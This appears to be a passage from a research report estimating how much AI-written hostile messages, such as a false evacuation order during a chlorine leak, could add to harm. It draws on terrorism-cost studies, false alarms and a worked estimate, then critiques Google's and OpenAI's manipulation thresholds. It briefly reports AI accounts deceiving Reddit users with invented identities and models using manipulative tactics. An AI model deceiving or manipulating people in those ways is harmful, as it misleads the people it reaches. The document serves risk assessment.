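For the version published in 2012, the researchers showed 625 people across the United States a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack, then surveyed them. CREATE, a centre at the University of Southern California that studies the risks and economics of terrorism, reports that 41% said they would still not consider shopping or dining in the district after six months. On average, employees would want 25% more pay to return to work there.

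CREATE puts the initial costs at just over $1 billion and the total over a decade at nearly $16 billion, and concludes that changes in behaviour cost 15 times as much as the immediate damage. These figures are roughly consistent. With a total of exactly $16 billion, the ratio would be 15 if the initial costs were $1 billion and about 13.5 if they were $1.1 billion. Burns, in *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, also gives about $15 of behavioural loss for each dollar lost to closure, deaths and injuries.

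The ratio rose from 8 to 15 because the ordinary losses fell from $1.9 billion to just over $1 billion. The behavioural loss was about $15 billion in both versions, so the rise does not mean that the survey found much more fear than the researchers had assumed.

The similar totals also do not mean that the survey confirmed the earlier assumptions. The extra pay people wanted was a hundred times the 0.25% in the working paper. If the original model's wage effect had been scaled up to match, it alone would have cost about $4.1 billion in the peak year, more than the model's entire original estimate of behavioural losses. The published version must have translated the answers differently or changed other inputs. According to its abstract, the researchers also supplemented the survey with earlier work on stigmatised property, so part of the estimate may still depend on the kind of comparison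 behind the 15% figure.

The survey has the same weakness as the London and Chicago studies. People who work elsewhere can easily tell a researcher they would want a quarter more pay to work near a contaminated site, but an office worker in Los Angeles with rent to pay might return for the old salary. Avoiding a restaurant is much easier than refusing to return to work, so the 41% may be a better guide to behaviour than the 25%.

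Burns describes how other respondents in the same research read about an earthquake that killed 195 people near Los Angeles. As in the dirty bomb scenario, officials declared the area safe within 30 days. These respondents were much less concerned, and less reluctant to visit or do business there, than those who read about the dirty bomb. Since the death tolls were similar, the kind of event had a large effect on the reaction. An estimate of behavioural loss for one type of attack could therefore be badly wrong for another, such as a cyberattack on a bank.

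Data from real attacks don't rely on what people say they would do. *The Effect of Terrorism on Employment and Consumer Sentiment* compares American counties where terrorist attacks succeeded with counties where they failed, assuming that success is largely a matter of chance. Successful attacks reduced the number of jobs and total earnings by about 2% in the following years. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey, but it doesn't separate the effects of fear from those of physical damage. It also averages over attacks that may have been very different from a dirty bomb.

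### How much did fear of flying cost?

People flew less in reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even though airports counted their passengers every month, estimates of what the fall in air travel cost still differ enormously.

*The Economic Impacts of a Terrorist Attack* (Gordon, 2005) used what happened after the 2001 attacks to estimate the cost of a future attack on an airliner, followed by a week without flights and two years of recovery. It fitted a trend to passenger numbers from before the 2001 attacks, projected it forward and attributed the whole gap between the projection and the actual numbers to those attacks. The estimate also included the spending on hotels, food and entertainment lost with each missing trip. Lost output came to between $249 billion and $394 billion, up to 95% of it after flights had resumed.

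The projection is the weak point, because the American economy was already in recession before the attack. In Gordon's own figures, year-on-year growth in passenger numbers fell from 6.1% in the first eight months of 2000 to 0.2% in the same months of 2001. A trend line that continued the earlier growth would therefore overstate the drop in passengers caused by the attack.

Rose and Blomberg report an estimate that does adjust for the earlier downturn, from *The economic impacts of the September 11 terrorist attacks*. It puts the fear-related loss, earlier given as around $100 billion, at $50 billion directly and $60 billion through knock-on effects. This estimate is not fully settled either, because adding the $26 billion of losses from closed businesses gives $136 billion, while the study's own total is only slightly above $100 billion.

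Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, used monthly data going back to 1986 to separate the effect of the attacks on airline demand from economic and seasonal changes. They found a temporary fall of more than 30% and a lasting one of about 7.4%, which had not faded by November 2003. Some of the lasting fall may come from longer security queues rather than fear. That part would still be a reaction to the attacks, but reassuring people about the danger would not reverse it.

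*The Role of Behavioral Responses in the Total Economic Consequences* (Rose, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2017) later modelled far smaller losses from new attacks, based on surveys of how people perceive risk. According to CREATE, an attack on an airliner would reduce economic output by $13 billion and one at an airport checkpoint by $17 billion, mostly because of fear of flying.

| Estimate | Loss | How the researchers set the baseline |
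|---|---|---|
| Gordon, a new attack on an airliner | $249–394 billion | Trend in earlier passenger numbers |
| Rose and Blomberg, the 2001 attacks | $110 billion | Trend adjusted for the earlier downturn |
| Rose and colleagues, a new attack on an airliner | $13 billion | Economic model without the attack, using survey answers about risk |

Part of the difference arises because Gordon measured gross output, which counts sales between businesses as well as final products. Giesecke and colleagues equate about $400 billion in gross output with roughly $240 billion in GDP. The GDP figure is still 18 times the most recent one. The attacks also differ, and the destruction of one airliner might frighten people less than four hijackings on the same morning.

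The choice of baseline can matter even more in estimates for the whole economy. Rose and Blomberg list one set of results, all based on the same economic data, in which the total cost of the 2001 attacks is $549 billion if the attacks caused all the losses of the recession and zero if they caused none.

A longer time window can also shrink the estimated loss, the opposite of what happens in the Los Angeles model. Werling and Horst (2009), in *Macroeconomic and Industry Impacts of 9/11*, put the net effect of the attacks between 2001 and 2006 at about 0.3% of one year's GDP, or $35 billion. Rose and Blomberg report that the same research team's average estimate for 2001 and 2002 alone was $94 billion. Later activity evidently made up some of the early losses, as when a family postpones a holiday until the following year. A model in which fear only accumulates would miss that recovery.

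### From public reaction to the damage multiplier

The dirty bomb and air-travel figures measure the entire public reaction, almost all of which belongs in H₀, but the ratios still help to set limits on M. Let R be the behavioural loss divided by the ordinary loss, and let a be the proportion by which AI-made messages increase the behavioural loss. If the messages leave the ordinary loss unchanged, then:

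M = 1 + a × R / (1 + R)

| R | M if messages raise the behavioural loss by 5% | M if they raise it by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.001 | 1.004 |
| 1.6 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 8.1 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 1.19 |

Since R / (1 + R) is always below 1, M can never exceed 1 + a, however large the public reaction is. The difference between ratios of 8 and 15 hardly affects M. A forecaster would learn much more from a good estimate of a, which none of these studies provides. For M to reach 2 when R is 15, the messages would have to more than double people's reaction to the news alone.

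The formula does not cover cases where the messages also change the physical damage, such as a blackout or a traffic jam inside a gas cloud. In these cases, a small increase in the number of people who act could push a system past its limit and add disproportionately more harm.

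## Why a crisis cannot be staged as an experiment, and what can be measured instead

The most direct way to measure how much AI-made messages add to the harm would be to stage the same chlorine leak hundreds of times, send the messages during a randomly chosen half of the leaks, and count the injuries. Nobody can do that, and the reasons apply to every step from message to damage.

### Obstacles common to every link

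The firmest limit is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible. They therefore measured mild outcomes, such as a signature or a small donation, as indicators of a larger risk. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a comprehension quiz. The same principle rules out causing lasting fear, so experimenters can't recreate the state of mind that the crisis adjustment factor is meant to account for.

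Real crises are too few and too varied to make up for this. *Collective response of human populations to large-scale emergencies* (2011) used mobile phone records for a large area and searched two years of news reports for emergencies there. It assembled eight, including bombings, a plane crash and storms. Emergencies can also differ greatly within the same city. *Earthquakes, Hurricanes, and Mobile Communication Patterns in the New York Metro Area* (Small, Becker and colleagues, 2015) reports that an earthquake in 2011 disrupted New York's normal pattern of calls and texts for about 90 minutes, while a hurricane the same year disrupted it for two days.

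Directly comparing crises with and without hostile messages could require hundreds of cases. As a rough calculation, suppose the number of injuries varies between similar leaks with a standard deviation of half the average, and hostile messages raise the average by 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a researcher would need about 390 leaks with messages and 390 without. If the messages doubled the injuries and the spread stayed the same, about six of each would be enough. A modest damage multiplier could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely.

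Researchers also never observe the same event without the messages. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russian state media spread several false explanations for it. *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident* reports that, in a survey of 500 local people, 18.6% had deliberately gone into the city less, although only 5.2% felt that their own health was at any risk. Some of them may have stayed away because of the false explanations, but the survey had no comparison city where the same attack happened and nobody heard them.

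Attackers also choose their messages, targets and timing, while experimenters usually test a sample and report the average. Suppose the possible messages raise departures by three percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 100 such messages would add about eight points. The attacker would still have to identify that message, which is hard to do by judgement alone. Most of the conference attendees who tried to pick the best vaccination reminder chose one that did not significantly raise uptake. Timing may be easier to exploit, since an attacker can wait for a night when officials are slow to respond. Akbulut and colleagues also tested only one-to-one conversations in which the AI was the persuader, whereas the attacker in the chlorine scenario uses a model to write material for a wider campaign.

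Even a perfect study would go out of date, because AI systems and people's habits both change. Linch considers it hard to know how persuasive AI systems were even three months earlier, and notes that experiments published before June 2026 tested models from 2024 and 2025. Residents who have already seen several fake alerts might check a warning they would have obeyed a year before.

### False alarms as natural experiments

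A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes people's circumstances roughly as an experimenter would have wanted. False alarms come close to the experiment researchers cannot stage, because people receive a frightening, untrue message without having agreed to take part in a study.

Just after 8 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to seek shelter immediately. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, a summary of the federal communications regulator's findings, reports that the state agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

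Nothing else was wrong in Hawaii that morning, so an ordinary Saturday is a reasonable guide to what people would have done without the alert. Because the alert went to the whole state, the change in behaviour includes the effects of people influencing one another, which trials that randomise individuals do not measure.

Emergency calls are one record of what people did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *False missile alert raises questions about preparedness*, the 911 system on Oahu, the most populous island, received more than 5,000 calls. The number of callers is less certain because many calls did not connect and some people presumably redialled. In a real attack, this congestion could have prevented injured people from calling an ambulance. NPSTC also quotes a state report that key officials could not contact each other that morning.

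UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* describes a study of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. The researchers used the earlier tweets as a baseline for each person. For many people, signs of anxiety lasted for days after officials withdrew the alert, which is a good reason not to stage a false alarm for research.

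According to Medical Xpress' *Missile strike false alarm most stressful for less anxious Hawaiians, study finds* (2019), the users who had been most anxious before the alert calmed down faster than the least anxious. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because people whose tweets happened to be unusually anxious in the weeks before the alert would tend to look calmer later anyway. The emotional words people tweet may also not reflect what they feel, as Warren (2019) points out in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*.

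Surveys add information missing from phone and Twitter records. Richard Ling and Brett Oppegaard surveyed 418 people, of whom 28% believed the alert at first, 45% were unsure and 27% did not believe it. About a quarter checked no other source. In the study described in University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, people looked for several signs that the warning was real, including what others were doing. People also asked on Twitter whether the threat was real, a theme that *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* identifies in tweets from the 38 minutes.

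Press interviews are weaker evidence. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, coded interviews with 207 people and counted 136 (66%) who had taken protective action. But journalists had chosen the interviewees, who did not all answer the same questions, and the protective actions included phoning someone to express emotion. Treating 66% as a follow-through rate would count those calls as equivalent to taking shelter.

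A false alarm in Connecticut in 2005 shows how widely responses can differ. A mistaken broadcast ordered the immediate evacuation of the entire state. A later survey found that 11% of residents had received the warning while it was on air, and only 1% of those had tried to leave Connecticut. That is about 0.11% of residents, or 110 people in a city of 100,000. Many people said they had stayed because the broadcast named no specific threat or area and because they could see nothing unusual outside. An AI-written text could easily name both a threat and an area, such as chlorine on a particular street, so 1% is not an upper limit on the share of recipients who would try to leave.

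The two false alarms are most informative about how people respond to an apparently official warning before anyone corrects it. Neither accompanied a real attack or tested whether AI writes more effective warnings than people do. Both came through official channels, which most attackers would have to hack or imitate. To learn more from the next false alarm, researchers could agree in advance with phone companies to compare people's movements on either side of the alert area's boundary.

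### Drills and virtual emergencies

Researchers can simulate a crisis with volunteers and randomise the messages they receive. In an online survey, Cuite, Shwom and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned evacuation messages to 1,716 coastal residents of Connecticut, New Jersey and New York, who read about two hypothetical storms. The design isolates the effect of the wording, but only on what people said they would do.

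*Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes* describes a field exercise in which volunteers went through decontamination as if after a chemical incident. Responders gave one group brief information, another the standard information, and a third fuller explanations based on psychological theory. More than a third of the group given standard information said that a lack of communication had made them anxious, compared with nobody in the group given fuller explanations.

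The exercise also gives some idea of how much less anxiety a drill causes than a real incident would. Volunteers rated the anxiety they felt at 3.24 on average, on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and the anxiety they would expect in a real incident at 5.50. People may predict their own fear badly, but the low anxiety during the exercise still made it hard for the researchers to relate anxiety to anything else they measured.

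*A Walk in the Park?* used a layout that would suit the crisis adjustment factor well. Participants explored a virtual city, and the researchers randomised both whether they received a weather warning and whether a thunderstorm then broke out. A similar experiment could use a gas leak and a false message telling people to leave:

crisis adjustment factor = (departures with leak and message − departures with leak alone) / (departures with message alone − departures with neither)

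An experiment with simulated danger would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the danger, which no false alarm or real attack can do. The thunderstorm study measured anxiety and the search for information rather than whether people left, and its participants were in a virtual city, where the storm could not harm them. The resulting factor would apply to simulated danger and could differ a good deal from the factor for a real leak.

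### Randomising whole communities

Researchers can measure the effect of neighbours by randomly choosing entire towns to receive a message. In the earlier example where b is 0.5, departures in the chosen towns would rise by eight percentage points. Dividing this by the four-point rise from a trial of individuals gives the social multiplier of 2. If the researchers leave some residents of each chosen town without a message, any rise in departures among them is a direct sign of their neighbours' influence.

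Such trials need a large number of towns, because people in the same town share roads, weather and local news, and so tend to behave alike. Let m be the number of participants per town and ρ the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between towns. Then:

effective sample size = total participants / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 towns, 1,000 participants in each and ρ at 0.05, the 20,000 participants provide only as much information as about 390 independent ones. If 30% of people would have left anyway, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, too wide to detect the eight-point rise. Recruiting 10,000 people per town would barely help, because the effective sample would still be about 400. Spreading the original 20,000 over 200 towns would raise it to about 3,400 and reduce the margin to roughly three points.

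No ethics board would approve sending false gas warnings to 100 towns. Researchers could instead randomise the wording of genuine safety advice or of a monthly alert test, and measure how many people close their windows or call a relative. That would give a social multiplier for a harmless action, but the multiplier could be higher in a crisis if people copy each other more when they are afraid.

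### Experiments on people who do not know

People who know they are in a study may pay more attention or try to please the researchers. The University of Zurich team avoided this problem by running GPT-4o accounts on Reddit without telling users they were being studied. According to Linch, the accounts' invented identities included a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's moderators objected that its users had come to talk to people and had never agreed to be research subjects. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. For some replies, the researchers had used a model to infer personal details, such as a user's age, sex and politics, from earlier posts. The team argued that the subject's importance to society justified breaking the rules, but it dropped its plans to publish after the backlash, so other researchers cannot check the striking results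 against a full paper.

Linch calls the study unethical and unfair, but also more realistic for that reason, since an attacker would lie too. But the study did not randomise its comparison with human users, so the AI's high ranking may partly reflect which posts each answered. The forum's users also faced no emergency or deadline. In a crisis, the objections would be far stronger, since a covert test message could send someone into the gas, and explaining the experiment afterwards could not undo the injury.

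Unannounced trials are easier to justify when every version of the message is true and helpful. The patients in the Californian vaccination trial did not choose to join an experiment on wording, but each text recommended something their health system already wanted them to do. Emergency agencies could compare versions of a real shelter order in the same way. They would learn how well official advice works, but not how well an attacker's messages would work against it.

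### Simulated people and expert forecasts

Researchers can use a language model to simulate 100,000 frightened residents in an afternoon and test anything on them without hurting anyone. The findings are useful only if the simulated residents change their minds as real ones do, and recent tests of this have had mixed results.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade real people and recorded many participants' beliefs after each message. They compared these conversations with ones where a simulated person took the human's place. Another model scored how human each participant seemed, out of 100. Real people averaged 80, while a language model only told to play the part averaged about 65. A version that tracked a network of related beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability averaged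 81.

The score of 81 rests on 50 conversations per group and a language model's judgement of what looks human, so it does not mean that the simulation predicts people accurately. The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of leading AI models by persuasiveness. A deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated person about eight points towards its position, but moved the network version about seven points away. Akbulut and colleagues found that models used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic conversations than in those with real participants.

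Adding more simulated people does not correct a simulator's bias, because they all share it. Developers can also check a simulator against plenty of calm conversations, but hardly any from emergencies such as gas leaks. For now, simulations are better suited to choosing which messages to test on people than to supplying a number for the chain.

Expert forecasts can account for things that no dataset contains, such as how a particular fire service communicates. In a structured exercise, each expert privately gives a best estimate and a 90% range for every link. The organisers include some questions with known answers and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten. The experts can then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates.

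This procedure shows where informed people disagree, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has. The 12 experts who estimated how much of a campaign video's laboratory effect would persist in real life gave answers from 1% to 60%, even though campaign videos are far more familiar than AI messages in a chemical emergency. Forecasters also improve by learning when they were wrong, and attacks of this kind are too rare to provide much feedback. Asking the same experts to predict the results of upcoming trials and alert tests would at least show whether their estimates of the individual links can be trusted.

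### Rare reactions that averages hide

An average can also describe the people it summarises poorly. When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 participants by how their beliefs changed during a conversation, 44 had moved only about four points on average. The other 40 had moved about 44 points, mostly early on, before partly drifting back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group. Their method divides people into groups whether or not distinct groups exist, so the boundary may be less sharp than it looks, but participants did differ widely in how much their beliefs changed.

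In a crisis, the people who matter most could be much rarer than that. One employee who shuts down a water plant because of a false message could do more harm than hundreds of extra drivers. An experiment with a few thousand people would probably include nobody like that, and finding no cases does not mean there are none. If a reaction occurs in a share p of people, the chance of seeing no cases among n participants is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with having seen none:

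upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Participants, with no cases seen | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases among a million people reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 77,000 | 0.004% | 39 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The sample size in the third row is about that of the largest AI persuasion experiments so far. Only participants who receive the message and have a chance to take the action in question count towards n. A study that ends with a survey scale therefore puts no upper bound on how many people would shut down a water plant. The bound also assumes that participants resemble the public, but researchers often exclude people in acute distress, who may be the most likely to react strongly.

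Showing that messages cause a rare reaction takes even more people than observing the reaction once. If the messages doubled the reaction's rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The table lists the design that seems most informative for each quantity in the chain, and the main gap it would leave.

| Quantity | Best available design | Main remaining gap |
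|---|---|---|
| Harm without the messages (H₀) | Surveys, health records and phone location data from past leaks | Each leak has different weather, roads and official advice |
| Reach | Delivery and opening times from false alarms and alert tests | Official alerts reach people more easily than a stranger's messages do |
| Change in action per person reached | Randomised trials that measure real actions | The actions are safe and cheap, and nobody is in danger |
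| Crisis adjustment factor | Virtual emergencies that randomise both the danger and the message | Participants know they are safe |
| Social multiplier | Trials that randomise many whole communities | Researchers can send only harmless messages |
| Harm per extra action | Traffic, power grid and gas models, checked against past incidents | Few records exist of systems close to their limits |
| Rare, extreme reactions | Very large trials, together with reports of real incidents | Trials exclude vulnerable people, and incident reports have no control group |

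## A worked estimate and what an assessment can report

Research can narrow the uncertainty about each link, but a company deciding whether to release a model has to combine its estimates of the links before that research is finished. The example below shows one way to do this, using invented inputs, so its results are not a forecast for any real city.

### A city with 5,000 spare places on its roads

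A chlorine leak threatens a city of 1,000,000 people. Officials ask the 50,000 who live nearest to leave and the other 950,000 to stay indoors. Without hostile messages, the 50,000 leave, and so do 95,000 (10%) of those asked to stay, for a total of 145,000. The roads can carry 150,000 people out before the gas reaches the main routes, which leaves room for 5,000 more.

An attacker then sends AI-made messages telling everyone to drive away. A forecaster gives each unknown a 90% range, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above it.

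| Invented input | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Reach among the 950,000 | 1% | 30% |
| Added departures among people reached | 1 percentage point | 15 percentage points |
| Social multiplier | 1 | 3 |

The second input already describes behaviour in the crisis, so the forecaster doesn't apply a crisis adjustment factor as well. The simplest way to combine the ranges is to multiply all the low ends together, then all the high ends:

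950,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 95 extra departures

950,000 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 3 = 128,250 extra departures

The second result is 1,350 times the first. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because each end requires the forecaster to be wrong in the same direction about all three inputs. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are at or below their low ends is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

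### From ranges to a distribution

A better method is to give each input a probability distribution and calculate the distribution of the product. The lognormal distribution is convenient for quantities that multiply. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. Each input's median is the square root of the product of its low and high ends, so the medians are a reach of 5.5%, an added 3.9 percentage points and a multiplier of 1.73. Multiplying these by 950,000 gives a median of about 3,500 extra departures.

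The spread of each input on the log scale is:

σ = ln(high end / low end) / 3.29

This gives 1.03 for reach, 0.82 for the effect on action and 0.33 for the social multiplier. For independent inputs, the squares add:

total σ = √(1.03² + 0.82² + 0.33²) ≈ 1.36

The 90% range for extra departures then runs from about 370 to 33,000. The chance that they exceed the 5,000 spare places is:

1 − Φ(ln(5,000 / 3,500) / 1.36) ≈ 40%

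The average is about 8,800, well above the median, because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. A forecaster who reported only "about 3,500" would describe an outcome with no traffic jam, even though the chance of a jam is 40%.

The lognormal shape is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If every value inside each range were equally likely and no value outside it were possible, the average would be about 23,600 and the chance of a jam about 84%. The lognormal seems more reasonable for reach, since most campaigns have small audiences and a few have enormous ones. But nobody has data on the shape for messages during a gas leak, so a forecaster should report results for more than one shape.

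### Which uncertainties matter most

Reach accounts for about 58% of the uncertainty about extra departures, measured as variance on the log scale, the effect on action for 36% and the social multiplier for 6%. If the forecaster learned that reach was exactly 5.5%, the 90% range would narrow to between about 810 and 15,000. Learning that the social multiplier was exactly 1.73 would barely narrow the range, which would still run from about 400 to 31,000.

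This ranking depends on the ranges the forecaster chose. Widening the range for the social multiplier to between 1 and 10 would raise its share to 22%. It also leaves out the baseline and the capacity of the roads, because the calculation treats both as known. For the chance of a jam, they can matter more than anything about the messages:

| Share of the 950,000 who leave anyway | Spare places on the roads | Chance that the messages cause a jam |
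|---|---|---|
| 8% | 24,000 | 8% |
| 9% | 14,500 | 15% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 40% |
| 10.5% | 250 | 97% |
| 11% | None | The roads jam without the messages |

Past leaks had baselines ranging from under a third of residents to well over half, so forecasters can't expect to know the baseline to within half a percentage point. Suppose instead that it follows a bell curve with a 90% range from 8% to 12%. The roads would then have a 33% chance of jamming without any hostile messages, and about 53% with them. The messages add 20 percentage points, half the increase estimated with a fixed baseline. An assessor who reported only the 53% would blame the attacker's messages for many jams that would have happened anyway.

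### Correlation, tipping points and official responses

Reach and the effect on action may be correlated. A hacked official alert could reach most of the city and also be unusually convincing, which would make the correlation positive. It would be negative if the attacker had to choose between texts that many people glance at and conversations that few people start. The table keeps each input's range the same and changes only the correlation between the logarithms of reach and of the effect on action.

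| Correlation | 90% range for extra departures | Chance of more than 5,000 | Chance of more than 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 670 to 18,000 | 36% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 370 to 33,000 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 230 to 52,000 | 41% | 5% |

Correlation hardly changes the chance of a jam here, because 5,000 is close to the median, but it changes the chance of a disaster more than tenfold between the first row and the last. If the roads had 50,000 spare places, the forecaster would have to account for correlation.

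A tipping point would change the shape of the distribution. Suppose that once extra departures pass 3,000, the streets look so busy that another 50,000 people decide to go. The median then jumps from 3,500 to about 53,500. If the tipping point were 4,000, the median would stay at 3,500. The chance of a jam would be 54% with the lower tipping point and 46% with the higher one. A small error about the tipping point can therefore change the median fifteenfold but the chance of a jam only modestly, so the chance of a jam is safer to report.

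Officials can also respond in ways that a fixed calculation leaves out. If the fire service rebuts the messages quickly and halves their effect on action, the chance of a jam falls from 40% to 22%. Reversing some inbound lanes to raise road capacity by 10% would cut it to about 10%. If calming the people who were leaving for other reasons lowered the baseline from 10% to 9%, the chance of a jam would be 15%, even if the hostile messages worked as well as before.

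### From extra departures to injuries

The first 5,000 extra departures in this city do almost no harm beyond the occasional car crash, because everyone still gets out in time. After that, each extra departure leaves one more person on the road when the gas arrives. The harm could be worse in practice, because a jammed road carries fewer cars than a busy one where traffic is still moving.

Suppose the leak alone injures 1,000 people, and anyone stuck on the road when the gas arrives has a 5% chance of injury. Then:

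| Extra departures | People stuck | Added injuries | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 (low end) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3,500 (median) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 8,800 (average) | 3,800 | 190 | 1.2 |
| 33,000 (high end) | 28,000 | 1,400 | 2.4 |

Averaging M over the whole distribution gives about 1.28, which is higher than M at the average number of departures. The average is higher because unusually large numbers of departures add injuries, while unusually small numbers don't reduce them. A forecaster who averages each input before calculating the harm will therefore tend to underestimate it.

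The victims would include people who never saw the messages. With 20,000 extra departures, 15,000 people would be stuck. If everyone on the road were equally likely to be at the back of the queue, about 4,500 of them would come from streets under evacuation orders.

No single value of M conveys all this, so an assessment could instead report the following, along with its assumptions. The last row assumes that one in 200 people stuck on the road dies.

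| Quantity | Result with the fixed 10% baseline |
|---|---|
| Extra departures | Median 3,500, 90% range 370 to 33,000 |
| Chance that the messages cause a jam | 40% |
| Average number of people stuck, if there is a jam | 14,300 |
| Chance that the messages at least double the injuries | 7% |
| Chance that the messages add more than 50 deaths | 14% |

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

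AI companies have to make a similar judgement when they decide whether a model is manipulative enough to need extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google takes precautions. Version 3.1, dated April, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

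A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The change must occur over the course of interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

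The definition sensibly requires a change in behaviour, because opinion shifts predicted petition signing poorly. But it sets no numerical threshold for "substantially" or "severe scale". In the invented city, the messages would add about 28 deaths on average, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether that was severe.

The reference to interactions also fits a chatbot better than a false alert. An attacker could have a model write 10,000 versions of an evacuation order and text them to residents, who would never interact with the model. Google's broader description of the risk, the misuse of manipulative capabilities to cause large-scale harm, would cover that case more easily than the threshold definition does.

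Google measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI. That baseline is the same as H₀ only if the attacker would otherwise have sent no messages. If the attacker would have hired people to write the messages, the relevant comparison is between AI-made and human-made messages.

For models that reach the threshold, Google recommends the same level of protection against theft as for models that could help with weapons or cyber attacks. It argues against costlier security partly because of the "lower velocity of harm" from manipulation and partly because society can defend itself. That argument is fair for a propaganda campaign that lasts for months, but much weaker for a false evacuation order, which could cause harm before officials issue a denial.

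Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and one for models that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation. A model that could make a local emergency moderately worse therefore falls below Google's only threshold for manipulation.

Google can still release a model that reaches the threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. This makes sense for one company's decision, because an attacker who can already use a rival's model gains little from Google's. But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can remain high while each release appears to add almost nothing.

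### OpenAI and the European code

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI later rated its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues object that this rating rested mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were. Such impressions rarely match how much a message changes people's minds.

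OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi quotes and rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

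OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. A false evacuation order would fit the description but resembles none of the examples.

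Akbulut and colleagues note that both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act's ban on subliminal techniques, for instance, applies only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A definition based on outcomes covers a one-way alert as readily as a conversation, but it is harder to test because a company can ethically measure only milder outcomes and has to estimate the rest of the chain leading to harm.

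OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN threats, cyber attacks and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers for each. It has not yet made such an estimate for manipulation and sets no tiers for it, describing its approach as being at an early stage. It argues that safeguards such as monitoring after release will often work better than testing a model beforehand.

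The worked estimate gives this argument some support. A test before release can measure only the effect on action. Reach is the larger source of uncertainty, and it depends on phone networks, platforms and the attacker's preparation. Monitoring could also catch someone who spends weeks drafting messages about a particular chemical plant. It would be much less useful against an attacker who writes them on the morning of the attack, and useless against one who runs an open model on a private computer.

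Testing before release would still be informative. If a new model doubled the effect on action in the invented city, the chance of a jam would rise from 40% to 60%. An assessor could not learn this from monitoring until somebody had misused the model.

OpenAI is more specific than Google about scale. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to losses of more than $1 billion, in a single incident. For an attack accompanied by messages, this wording can be read in two ways. If the messages have to cause more than 50 deaths, the chance of meeting the definition in the invented city is 14%. If the messages only have to contribute to an incident in which more than 50 people die, a leak that would have killed 60 people anyway could qualify even if the messages added only a few deaths. OpenAI would need to choose one reading before anyone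 could compare an estimate with the limit.

### How published model reports answer

The reports that companies publish with new models mostly state whether the model has crossed a threshold. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model had reached neither the manipulation threshold nor the lower "alert threshold", which signals that a model may be getting close. The model was more manipulative than the comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more so than earlier models.

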